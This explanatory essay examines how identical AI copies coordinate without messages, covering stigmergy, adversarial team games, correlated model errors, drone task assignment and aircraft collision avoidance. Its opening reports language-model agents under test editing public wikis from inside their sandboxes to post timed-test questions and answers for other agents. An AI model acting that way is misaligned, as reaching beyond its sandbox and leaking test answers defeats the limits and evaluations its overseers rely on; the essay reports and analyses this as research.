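Some actions leave traces that remain after the agent has gone. If a drone drops a bundle of life jackets on a roof, the next drone can see that the site no longer needs any. Biologists call coordination through such traces *stigmergy*, a term first used for the way termites build their nests.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied language-model agents that OpenAI was testing. In May and June 2026, these agents discovered they could edit some small public wikis from inside their sandboxes, the isolated environments where the tests ran. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions and kept no memory after its test. Agents that had reached later questions posted the questions and their answers to help others on the same test.

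The agents were therefore communicating through the notes they left on the wikis. But they had not agreed beforehand where to write, what to call themselves or how to word their notes. De Marzo and colleagues examined how shared conventions on these points emerged across 1,201 usernames, most of them probably used by one agent each.

In all three cases, agents tended to choose an option about as often as it appeared in what they could see. If a page accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits, newcomers chose it about a fifth of the time. Current visibility mattered more than past popularity. Among pages with similar numbers of previous authors, one with ten recent edits was eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as one with a single recent edit. The usernames were made from 256 different pieces, such as "Scout" or "Helper", used 4,128 times in total.

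For wording, De Marzo and colleagues describe the probability that an agent uses form A rather than form B as

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ,

where ρ is the share of visible uses that have form A, and μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities of using each form out of habit when only the other is visible. For example, agents that saw only "#4" as the name of the fourth question still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. The two habit terms added up to 0.09 on average for names coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic choices such as capital letters. Agents with similar training may share habits without seeing each other's work, but they had to pick up the coined names from the wiki.

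This copying tended to make each page consistent with itself but different from other pages. When the majority form on a page differed from the majority form in recent uses elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

It is unclear how much of this was copying, because the logs show what was visible to the agents but not what they read. Agents with the same test also arrived at about the same time, so a busy page was often the one newcomers needed. This could explain some of the pattern in where they wrote. De Marzo and colleagues argue that copying helped agents find useful answers, but they did not measure whether it improved the agents' results.

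Copying also doesn't ensure that the first choice was good. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied more often than people or two statistical search programs did. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how much it earned was 0.87 to 0.90 for the search programs, but only 0.25 for the language-model agents. A bad first choice hardly matters if the aim is just to agree on a name, but if the aim is to find the rooftop where people need help, copying an early mistake sends the whole team to the wrong place. In a differing task, the drones need to do the opposite and avoid any roof that already has life jackets.

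### What must be visible

For an action or trace to replace a message, the partner must see it before making its own choice. The action must also depend on what the first drone knows, and the partner must be able to recognise it and know the rule behind it. Because the copies share a policy, the partner already knows the rule, but it may not have a clear view. It also needs some way to tell whether a trace is still current. A bundle on a roof may mean that everyone there has a life jacket, but more people may have climbed up since the drone left.

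It also helps if the first drone knows that its partner has seen it. If B turns towards the mill without knowing whether A is watching, B is in the same position as a general who has sent a messenger and received no reply. If each drone can see that the other is watching, the turn becomes common knowledge at once. In the example of the flare over the mill, B was behind a ridge and could see neither the flare nor A's turn towards it.

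## What does an opponent gain when every copy runs the same policy?

So far the drones have lost their radio because a mast fell, but somebody could also jam it, and a jammer probably wants the mission to fail. Suppose an armed group is trying to keep help out of the valley. To predict what the drones will do, it needs their policy and their local histories, just as the drones do to predict each other. It may even know some of those histories better than the other drones do, because it can put things in front of drone B that drone A can't see.

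### When an opponent captures one copy

An opponent who captures one drone has the policy of all six. They can run it on an imagined situation to see what any copy would do there, apart from differences caused by random draws and rounding, without understanding how the network works. The captured drone also contains everything the team prepared in advance, such as the list of meeting places and the rule for dividing up sites.

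The risk that an opponent captures a drone and learns the shared policy grows with the size of the fleet. If each drone has an independent 5% chance of capture, the chance of losing at least one of n drones is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 26% for six drones and over 99% for a hundred. The owner of a large fleet should therefore assume that an opponent will eventually have the policy. If the owner trained each drone separately, a captured one would reveal much less about the others, but the team would lose the conventions that copies share.

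### A coin game against an opponent who knows the policy

Game theorists call this kind of contest an *adversarial team game*. The members of a team share one payoff, and a single opponent gains whatever they lose. The idea goes back to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997), which analyzed games in which each player moves once. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) extended it to games with a sequence of moves. It distinguished teams that can talk during the game, teams that can only plan together beforehand, and teams that can do neither.

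In a simple example, two copies each choose heads or tails, and an opponent who knows their policy guesses a side. The copies win only if they choose the same side and the opponent guesses the other one. If the copies always choose heads, the opponent guesses heads and they never win. If each copy flips its own fair coin, they match half the time and the opponent guesses wrong in half of those cases, so the copies win 1/4 of the time.

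No other way of choosing independently does better. Suppose A chooses heads with probability *p* and B with probability *q*. The copies win with probability *pq* if the opponent guesses tails and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if it guesses heads, and the opponent makes the guess that gives the copies the smaller chance. If *p* + *q* is at most 1, then *pq* is at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/4. If *p* + *q* is more than 1, the same argument applies to (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Farina (2021) gives this proof in *Correlated strategies and team coordination* for a version of the game with the opponent's heads and tails swapped.

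Now suppose both copies have the same secret random bit and use it to choose the side. They always match, and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so the copies win 1/2 of the time. A perfect communication link between the copies couldn't improve on this, because the opponent can always guess by flipping a coin.

If each of *n* copies flips a private coin, all the coins land on the same side with probability 2 × 1/2ⁿ, and the opponent guesses wrong in half of those cases. The copies therefore win with probability 1/2ⁿ, while copies that share a secret seed still win half the time.

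| Copies | Each flips its own coin | Secret shared seed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |

Adding options helps a team only if its copies share a secret seed. If the six drones must all land on one of six roofs, and the opponent can block one roof, a team with a secret seed succeeds 5/6 of the time. Copies that choose independently can do no better than each flipping a coin between two of the roofs, which still succeeds only 1.6% of the time. In *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016), Basilico, Celli and colleagues studied how much a team can lose by choosing independently. For *k* team members with *m* actions each, a secret shared plan can do up to *m*ᵏ⁻¹ times as well as independent choices. In the coin game, this is a factor of 2 for two copies and 32 for six.

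If the opponent in this example had to commit to its own strategy first, its best option would be to flip a coin. Two copies that both chose heads would then win half the time, even without a seed. If the opponent instead knows the copies' policy, their chance of winning falls to 1/4 without a seed but stays at 1/2 with a secret one, so knowing the policy alone helps the opponent only when the copies have no secret seed. According to *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025), team games generally have a gap like the one between 1/2 and 1/4 when the members can't correlate their choices.

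### What a shared seed does and does not provide

A shared random seed makes the team's joint choice unpredictable to outsiders. In Farina's analogy, the team picks one of several sealed envelopes at random just before the game, and each envelope contains a complete plan for every member. The members could pick the same envelope without exchanging messages by feeding the time on a common clock into the same random number generator.

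But an opponent that has captured a drone can run the same generator with its own clock and get the same output. Loading a secret number into every drone before take-off prevents this only until the opponent captures one that carries it, and every copy has to. The drones would need a link to replace the number, and the jammer has blocked it.

The seed can be short, because Celli and Gatti proved that a team never needs to choose among more joint plans than the opponent has sequences of moves. In the coin game the team needs only two plans, so one secret bit per round is enough.

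A seed also contains no information about what any copy has seen. Celli and Gatti show this with a game that includes a "spy", a team member who sees the opponent's move but can't act on it. Suppose the opponent leaves one of six landing sites open. One drone sees which, and the other five must all land there. If the drones can communicate, they always succeed. If they have only a secret seed, they all choose the same site but have to guess which one is open, so they succeed 1/6 of the time. If each chooses independently at random, their chance of success is 1 in 7,776.

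These examples are extreme. Celli and Gatti also generated games with random payoffs and found much smaller losses. For games with two team-mates and about 2,000 possible endings, talking during play could in theory multiply the team's payoff by more than 45, but on average it less than doubled the payoff. But a raft that needs all six drones is closer to the extreme examples, because five drones at the right roof achieve nothing.

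A team that can't talk during the game is like a single player with a bad memory. When drone B moves, the player has forgotten everything it saw as drone A. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) connects the loss from not communicating with the loss from forgetting, and *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) covers both team games and games with imperfect recall. Poor memory also makes planning harder. Celli and Gatti found that computing the team's best strategy takes polynomial time if the team can talk during the game, but is NP-hard if it can't.

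### One false signal

A seed helps when several options are equally good, but not against a deception that makes one option look better than the rest. If six copies see the same false distress signal and their policy classifies it as real, they all fly to it.

Suppose a false signal has a 10% chance of fooling any one drone. Six identical drones with the same inputs and no random draws are either all fooled or all safe, so the chance that the signal fools the whole team is also 10%. If the six drones ran different systems that made independent errors, the chance of fooling all six would be one in a million.

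Different views can protect the copies, because a drone behind a ridge doesn't see the false signal and carries on with its work. A working link can undo that protection if the drones pass on what they see without checking it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that similar agents can react in step to common information and can spread shared errors through a network. Buying the drones from six companies might not help much, because the same paper finds that a model's provider is a weak guide to whether it fails independently.

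### Mistakes that coincide

Copies can also make the same mistake when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like a disease that destroys a field planted with one crop. In the paper's model, two firms rank the same job candidates, and each hires one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next candidate on the same list, with the same errors, when a fresh ranking might have put a better candidate first.

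Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The firms could go back to their own evaluators, but copies have the same evaluator built in. The loss may be modest, though. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to gravely threaten overall welfare.

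Even language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random errors would match a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, tested on questions with more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

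Measuring models in pairs can understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%, though that result rests on just 17 problems. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examined a much larger set of errors, 53,382 cases in which one of 14 systems had all the facts right but chose the wrong action. Of these errors, 56% came in situations where at least seven of the systems failed, compared with 16% expected by chance. An opponent who knows where one system fails may therefore know something about where the others fail, even without capturing a copy.

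Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested actual copies. They gave each player in a game of Hanabi one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints. Language models had to work out each player's convention from the record of the opening rounds. Three copies of a model acted as a player's three team-mates, reading the same record but with separate random draws. The table gives the results for players whose behaviour offered some evidence of their convention.

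| Three observers | One observer is wrong | All three are wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |
| Different Claude models | 17% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

Opus was wrong about a third as often as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of Opus were all wrong together more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. Beaumaster and Schrater measure this overlap by the number of independent observers that would all be wrong as often as the three copies. If one observer is wrong with probability *e* and all three are wrong with probability *f*, this number is ln *f* / ln *e*. It was 1.64 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.11 for Opus. The mixed Claude models were all wrong together less often than the Opus copies, although they were individually less accurate. Most of the overlap arose because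 some players were hard for every model to read, so the use of identical copies doesn't explain all of it.

Whether shared errors hurt depends on the task. Suppose two drones are each wrong 20% of the time. If only one needs to be right, as when they search for a survivor, they fail 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% when their errors are fully shared. If both must be right, as with the raft, they fail 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. So without an opponent, shared errors can help copies in a matching task. But the 20% error rate describes ordinary conditions, and an opponent who knows which situations the policy gets wrong can make them much more common.

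### Are human forces any less predictable?

An opponent that captures the policy can test how it reacts in any number of hypothetical situations. Human forces are predictable too, because armies teach a common doctrine, partly so that units can anticipate each other when they lose contact. Opponents can read the manuals, but they can't use them to test a soldier's reactions in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people differ from each other more than copies do. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, two copies gave the same answer far more often than two people did, even when the goal was to give different answers. An opponent could therefore have guessed one copy's answer from another's much more reliably than one person's from another's. But those people shared no doctrine, so the difference between copies and a trained force would be smaller.

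*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, which alone makes the errors correlate. The human figure comes from another study, which may have measured errors differently.

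The closest evidence on shared training comes from Beaumaster and Schrater's study of a forecasting tournament with 6,608 participants. Forecasters randomly assigned the same training had no more errors in common than those with different training. This suggests that people can learn a common method without making more of the same mistakes, although military training goes much deeper than a forecasting course. Pairs who worked on the same team and saw each other's forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, but the organisers may not have assigned people to teams at random.

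People's errors still coincide. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, about 20 times the 0.15% that independent errors would produce. The three copies of Opus were all wrong 9% of the time, and independent errors would again have produced 0.15%. The tasks were too different for a conclusive comparison.

In a fair test, researchers would train human crews and copies of a model on the same doctrine, then give both groups the same situations and information. An outside predictor would forecast everyone's actions from the doctrine alone, then again after studying one member of each group. If copies are more predictable than people who share a doctrine, studying one copy should improve forecasts for the other copies more than studying one person improves forecasts for the rest of the crew. The researchers could also insert false reports and count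 how often each one misled a whole group. They should test the copies with and without a secret seed, because a seed might make them harder to predict than people when several choices are equally good.

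## What happens to real aircraft and drones that coordinate this way?

Engineers were putting identical planning programs on teams of drones more than twenty years ago, a method they called *implicit coordination*. Each drone plans for the whole team and then carries out its own part, assuming its partners have made the same plan. The method relies on the argument that identical copies will reach the same plan, but engineers soon found that this can fail when the drones have observed different things.

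### One planner copied to every drone

A central planner uses the positions of all the drones and sites to decide which drone goes where. If it runs on a single computer, the team depends on that computer and the links to it. Copying the planner to every drone removes this single point of failure. But Alighanbari and How (2005) point out in *Decentralized Task Assignment for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that the copies produce the same plan only if they all have the same information about the situation. Their simulations show that the drones need to agree on this information and that reaching agreement can take a long time.

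Even a small disagreement can make the drones' plans conflict. Suppose one of drones A and B must cover a mill and the other a school, and the planner chooses the assignment with the shortest total distance. Both drones have A at 4 km from the mill and 6 km from the school, and B at 5 km from the mill. B measures its own distance to the school as 7.1 km, but A's slightly outdated information about B puts that distance at 6.9 km.

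| Assignment | Total by A's figures | Total by B's figures |
|---|---|---|
| A to the mill, B to the school | 10.9 km | 11.1 km |
| A to the school, B to the mill | 11.0 km | 11.0 km |

A ranks the first plan higher and flies to the mill. B ranks the second higher and also flies to the mill. Either plan would have been within 100 metres of the best one, but with each drone following a different plan, neither goes to the school. The planner is most likely to fail this way when two plans are nearly tied, just as rounding errors matter most when a language model assigns two words nearly equal probabilities. Six drones and six sites have 720 possible assignments, so near-ties are likely to be common.

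In Alighanbari and How's remedy, the drones first share what they know, which brings their pictures closer together, though they will never match perfectly. Each drone makes a plan, and then they share their planning data and plan again. In the example, A and B could send each other their own distances. Both would then use 7.1 km and choose the second plan. If 7.1 km were wrong, they might fly an extra 100 metres, but they wouldn't go to the same site, because both would be using the same number.

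In simulation, the second step reduced conflicting assignments and improved the team's performance. Alighanbari's doctoral thesis, *Robust and decentralized task assignment algorithms for UAVs*, reports that the resulting plans are free of conflicts even when the drones start with inconsistent information. But the second step needs a working communication link while the drones are deciding what to do.

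Stale information can make drones fly much farther. In *UAV Team Decision and Control using Efficient Collaborative Estimation*, Shima, Rasmussen and Chandler simulated two drones that had to perform several tasks on two targets. With perfect information, the drones flew about 57 km in total. When every message arrived two seconds late and the drones did nothing to correct for the delay, they flew about 100 km.

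The researchers then had the drones track each other by dead reckoning, sending an update only when a partner's estimate would have drifted too far. Each drone also assumed that it knew its partner's steering commands, because both were following the same plan. The total fell to about 80 km. Shared knowledge of the plan and a few well-timed messages therefore eliminated 20 of the 43 km that the delay had added, though this was a single scenario.

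The method works for positions because a partner can calculate them. Shima and colleagues distinguish positions from internal states such as fuel level, which a partner can't estimate unless the drone reports them. Their simulation assumed that internal states didn't change during the relevant period. If a drone unexpectedly leaked fuel, that assumption would be false, and its partners would keep planning without accounting for the lost fuel.

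### Agreeing on the plan instead of the picture

If a shared picture is slow to build and small errors can still spoil it, the drones can instead try to agree directly on who goes where. *Consensus-Based Auctions for Decentralized Task Assignment* (Brunet, 2008) presents a method for this in which drones bid for tasks. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) published the method in a journal as *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*.

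In the simplest version, each drone takes one task. It keeps a list of the highest bid it has heard of for each site and who made it. Then:

1. A drone without a site looks for sites where its own bid would beat the highest one on its list, and bids on the best of these.
2. It sends its list to the drones within range.
3. When it receives a list, it keeps the higher of the two bids for each site. If another drone has outbid it, it gives up the site and returns to the first step.

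Suppose A and B bid 10 minus their distance in kilometres. Both first choose the mill, A with a bid of 6 and B with a bid of 5. After they exchange lists, B gives up the mill and takes the school. They fly 11.1 km in total, which is 100 metres more than the best plan. But A didn't need B's distance from the school, so the disagreement that made the copied planner fail has no effect here. If a drone's view of the world is wrong, its bid may be too high or too low, and the wrong drone may win. The team still ends up with one winner per site, as long as the drones use the same names for the sites and have a way to settle equal bids, such as a serial number. Likewise, in Brunet's simulations, uncertainty about the environment could make the assignments much worse, but it didn't affect how quickly the drones agreed on them.

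The team also loses some quality because bidding is greedy. Suppose A bids 10 for the mill and 9 for the school, while B bids 9 for the mill and 0 for the school. A wins the mill and B is left with a worthless site, so the total is 10. If A had taken the school and B the mill, the total would have been 18. Brunet proves that the auction achieves at least half the best possible total, and in his simulations of the simplest version the shortfall stayed below 6%.

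The number of messages depends on how the drones are connected. If a message needs up to *D* hops to reach every drone, then after *D* rounds they all know the highest bid, and no drone can overturn it. The next-highest surviving bid takes at most *D* more rounds, and so on, so six drones bidding for six sites need at most 6*D* rounds. If they are all within range of each other, the limit is six rounds, or 36 short broadcasts. If they are strung out in a line along the valley, with five hops from end to end, the limit is 30 rounds, or 180 broadcasts. Each broadcast contains only a bid and a drone's number for each site, which is far less data than a map or a camera image.

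In a second version of the auction, each drone collects a bundle of tasks, bidding on each according to how much it would improve the drone's total score. Brunet compared this version with Alighanbari and How's two-step planner in a simulated mission to find and track targets. Drones using either method found about the same share of the targets, but those using the auction reacted faster and kept better track of targets once they had found them.

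Neither method helps when the drones can't communicate. A drone that receives no lists has only its own bids to compare, so it assigns itself whatever it bid highest on. The engineers who started from identical planners improved them by adding messages, and then by choosing their contents more carefully.

### Through a forest without messages

Drones don't have to exchange messages for a narrower task, flying close together without colliding. In *Perception-Aware Multi-UAV Implicit Coordination in the Wild*, Boldrer, Kamler and colleagues (2026) flew two or three drones at a time among trees, without satellite navigation or a radio link between the drones.

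Each drone carries a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by laser. From its measurements, the drone works out its own movement, builds a map of the trees and branches around it, and finds its neighbours by the reflective markers on their frames. The drones all follow the same rule, which each repeats many times as it flies:

1. Start with all the space within 5 metres.
2. For each neighbour in view, remove everything beyond the plane halfway between the two drones. If they are already very close, remove everything too near the neighbour instead.
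3. Remove the space that trees or other obstacles block.
4. Find the average position of the points that remain, giving more weight to those near the next point on the route.
5. Fly towards that average, but only through space that the sensor can currently see. If the average lies outside the field of view, turn to face it first.

A simple way for two drones to share space is for each to stay on its own side of the plane halfway between them. If they can see each other, both will calculate nearly the same plane, because it depends only on their two positions. Neither needs to know where the other is going or what else it has seen. The rule includes a safety margin because their measurements differ slightly.

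A standoff is still possible when several drones meet and each one's route is blocked. Every drone then shifts its aim by almost 90 degrees to the same side, which the designers chose in advance. If two drones meet head-on and each moves to its own right, they pass each other. They don't need serial numbers to break the symmetry, because "right" is a different direction in space for each of them.

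Boldrer and colleagues tested the rule in simulations where ten drones start on a circle and have to cross it at the same time, with no obstacles except each other. They compared different safety margins with a planner that treats the other drones as ordinary obstacles.

| Rule | Drones that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Other drones treated as obstacles | 11% | 38 s |
| Shared rule, no margin | 98% | 60 s |
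| Shared rule, 0.5 m margin | 100% | 46 s |
| Shared rule, 1 m margin | 100% | 47 s |

The researchers call the first planner greedy because it takes whatever free space it can see and leaves none for its neighbours. The few drones that get through do so faster. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of sharing space, since this planner also chose its next target in a simpler way. But most of its ten drones failed even though they all ran the same program with the same kind of sensor, so identical software was useful only when it contained a rule that worked well if every drone followed it.

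A wider vertical field of view also helped. Ten larger drones took 55 seconds on average to cross a circle with obstacles in it when their sensors covered 59 degrees vertically, and 38 seconds when the sensors had no vertical limit.

The outdoor flights used the narrower sensor and the 0.5-metre margin. Two drones flew 40 metres through dense forest, three flew 80 metres over open ground beside a forest, and three flew 40 metres through a backyard with trees. Average speeds ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 metres per second. Boldrer and colleagues describe the flights as successful, but they don't report how many they attempted or how many failed. The success rates come from the simulations, so the field tests show that the system can work outdoors, but not how reliably.

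Collision avoidance suits this approach because a neighbour near enough to hit is usually near enough to see. The drones in these tests also had their destinations before they took off, so they never had to decide which of them should go where or whether to abandon one site for another. A drone can't settle those questions by looking at the machine next to it. The researchers plan to add a small amount of communication for decisions about the mission as a whole.

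### Why airliners still send a message

Large passenger aircraft also carry systems that tell pilots how to avoid a collision. These have had far more real use than any drone swarm, though they do exchange messages. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) reviews the two main ones. TCAS has been in wide use since the mid-1990s, and ACAS X is its successor.

When TCAS detects a threat, it estimates what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended. It assumes that the pilots take five seconds to react and that the other aircraft keeps its present course. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation.

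Two aircraft approaching head-on at the same height could each calculate that climbing was best, and if both climbed, they might still collide. TCAS therefore lets the aircraft with the lower address choose first. Each aircraft has a unique address in its transponder, the radio device that answers radar signals. The first aircraft then sends the other aircraft one of two instructions, "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend", and the second aircraft chooses from the remaining manoeuvres.

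The addresses alone would be enough to break the symmetry, since a standing rule could have the aircraft with the lower address climb and the other descend. But the best direction depends on the situation, and such a rule might require an aircraft that is already descending fast to climb. The message lets the leader choose using its own information and still makes clear which way the follower should go. It has only two possible values, so a single bit is enough.

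Avoiding a collision by turning is more complicated, because aircraft should turn the same way when they meet head-on and opposite ways when one is overtaking the other. It is less clear which they should do when their paths cross. The version of ACAS X for large drones therefore has a separate table for choosing which message to send.

ACAS X comes especially close to a team of copies. Its designers computed the best action for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table, which manufacturers load into the aircraft. Two aircraft with the same version of the table share a policy, much as the rescue drones do. One could, in principle, predict the other by looking up its action. Instead, the designers assumed when computing the table that the other aircraft accelerates at random, and they used a coordination message to rule out conflicting choices. The other aircraft therefore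 doesn't need to be a copy. ACAS X can coordinate with the older TCAS, which works by very different logic, because both use the same rule for choosing a leader and the same messages.

Depending on prediction is also risky because the two aircraft measure each other's position with different errors. When they are at nearly the same height, a small error can change which direction looks better. As with the copied drone planners, identical logic is most likely to give conflicting answers when the options are nearly tied.

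Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its advice. These figures don't show how much of the benefit comes from the message.

The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows that coordination can fail even when the equipment works. The TCAS instruction was to climb for one crew and to descend for the other. An air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. The TCAS instructions were safe only if both crews followed them, and one crew was following a different instruction that the other aircraft's system had no information about.

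### Weapons that choose for themselves

Some weapons also have to divide up targets after launch, although much less is public about how they do it. Aircraft can fire Britain's Brimstone anti-armour missile in salvoes. Each missile can use its own radar to look for vehicles in an area chosen before launch, so much of the coordination can happen in advance. If the aim is to hit as many vehicles as possible, this is a differing task, because the missiles need to choose different vehicles. Missiles that arrive at different times or search different areas have different views, which help them do this.

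Russia's V2U attack drones reportedly recognise each other by their coloured wings. The colours would serve the same purpose as the reflective markers on Boldrer and colleagues' drones, and if each drone in a group had its own, the colours could also work as visible serial numbers. Reports differ on whether the V2U has a radio it can use in flight. If it does, the colours may only be a backup. Otherwise, the drones can coordinate only through sight and prior instructions. Even if the drones can recognise each other, that doesn't establish that they divide up targets or change their plans together.

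Most research on flying drones in groups still assumes a radio link. Of the ten earlier methods that Boldrer and colleagues compare with their own, only three work without messages. In the others, the drones share their positions and speeds, and sometimes their intended paths, over a network such as Wi-Fi. A drone that knows its neighbour's intended path can plan around it instead of waiting to see where the neighbour goes. But delayed or lost messages can cause collisions, and all the drones depend on the same network.

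### Soldiers who lose contact

Human armies coordinate in a similar way, which the US Army calls *mission command*. Commanders explain the purpose of an operation and the result they want, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Units that share this intent, and the same training, can keep working towards the goal when orders no longer reach them or no longer fit the situation. But shared intent doesn't give them the same view. At the Battle of Balaclava in 1854, the British commander, Lord Raglan, could see from high ground that Russian troops were removing captured guns, and he sent his cavalry an order to stop them. Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley below, received the order and wanted the same outcome, but he misunderstood which guns Raglan meant because he could not see them. The Light Brigade charged a different Russian battery, at the far end of the valley, and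 suffered terrible losses.
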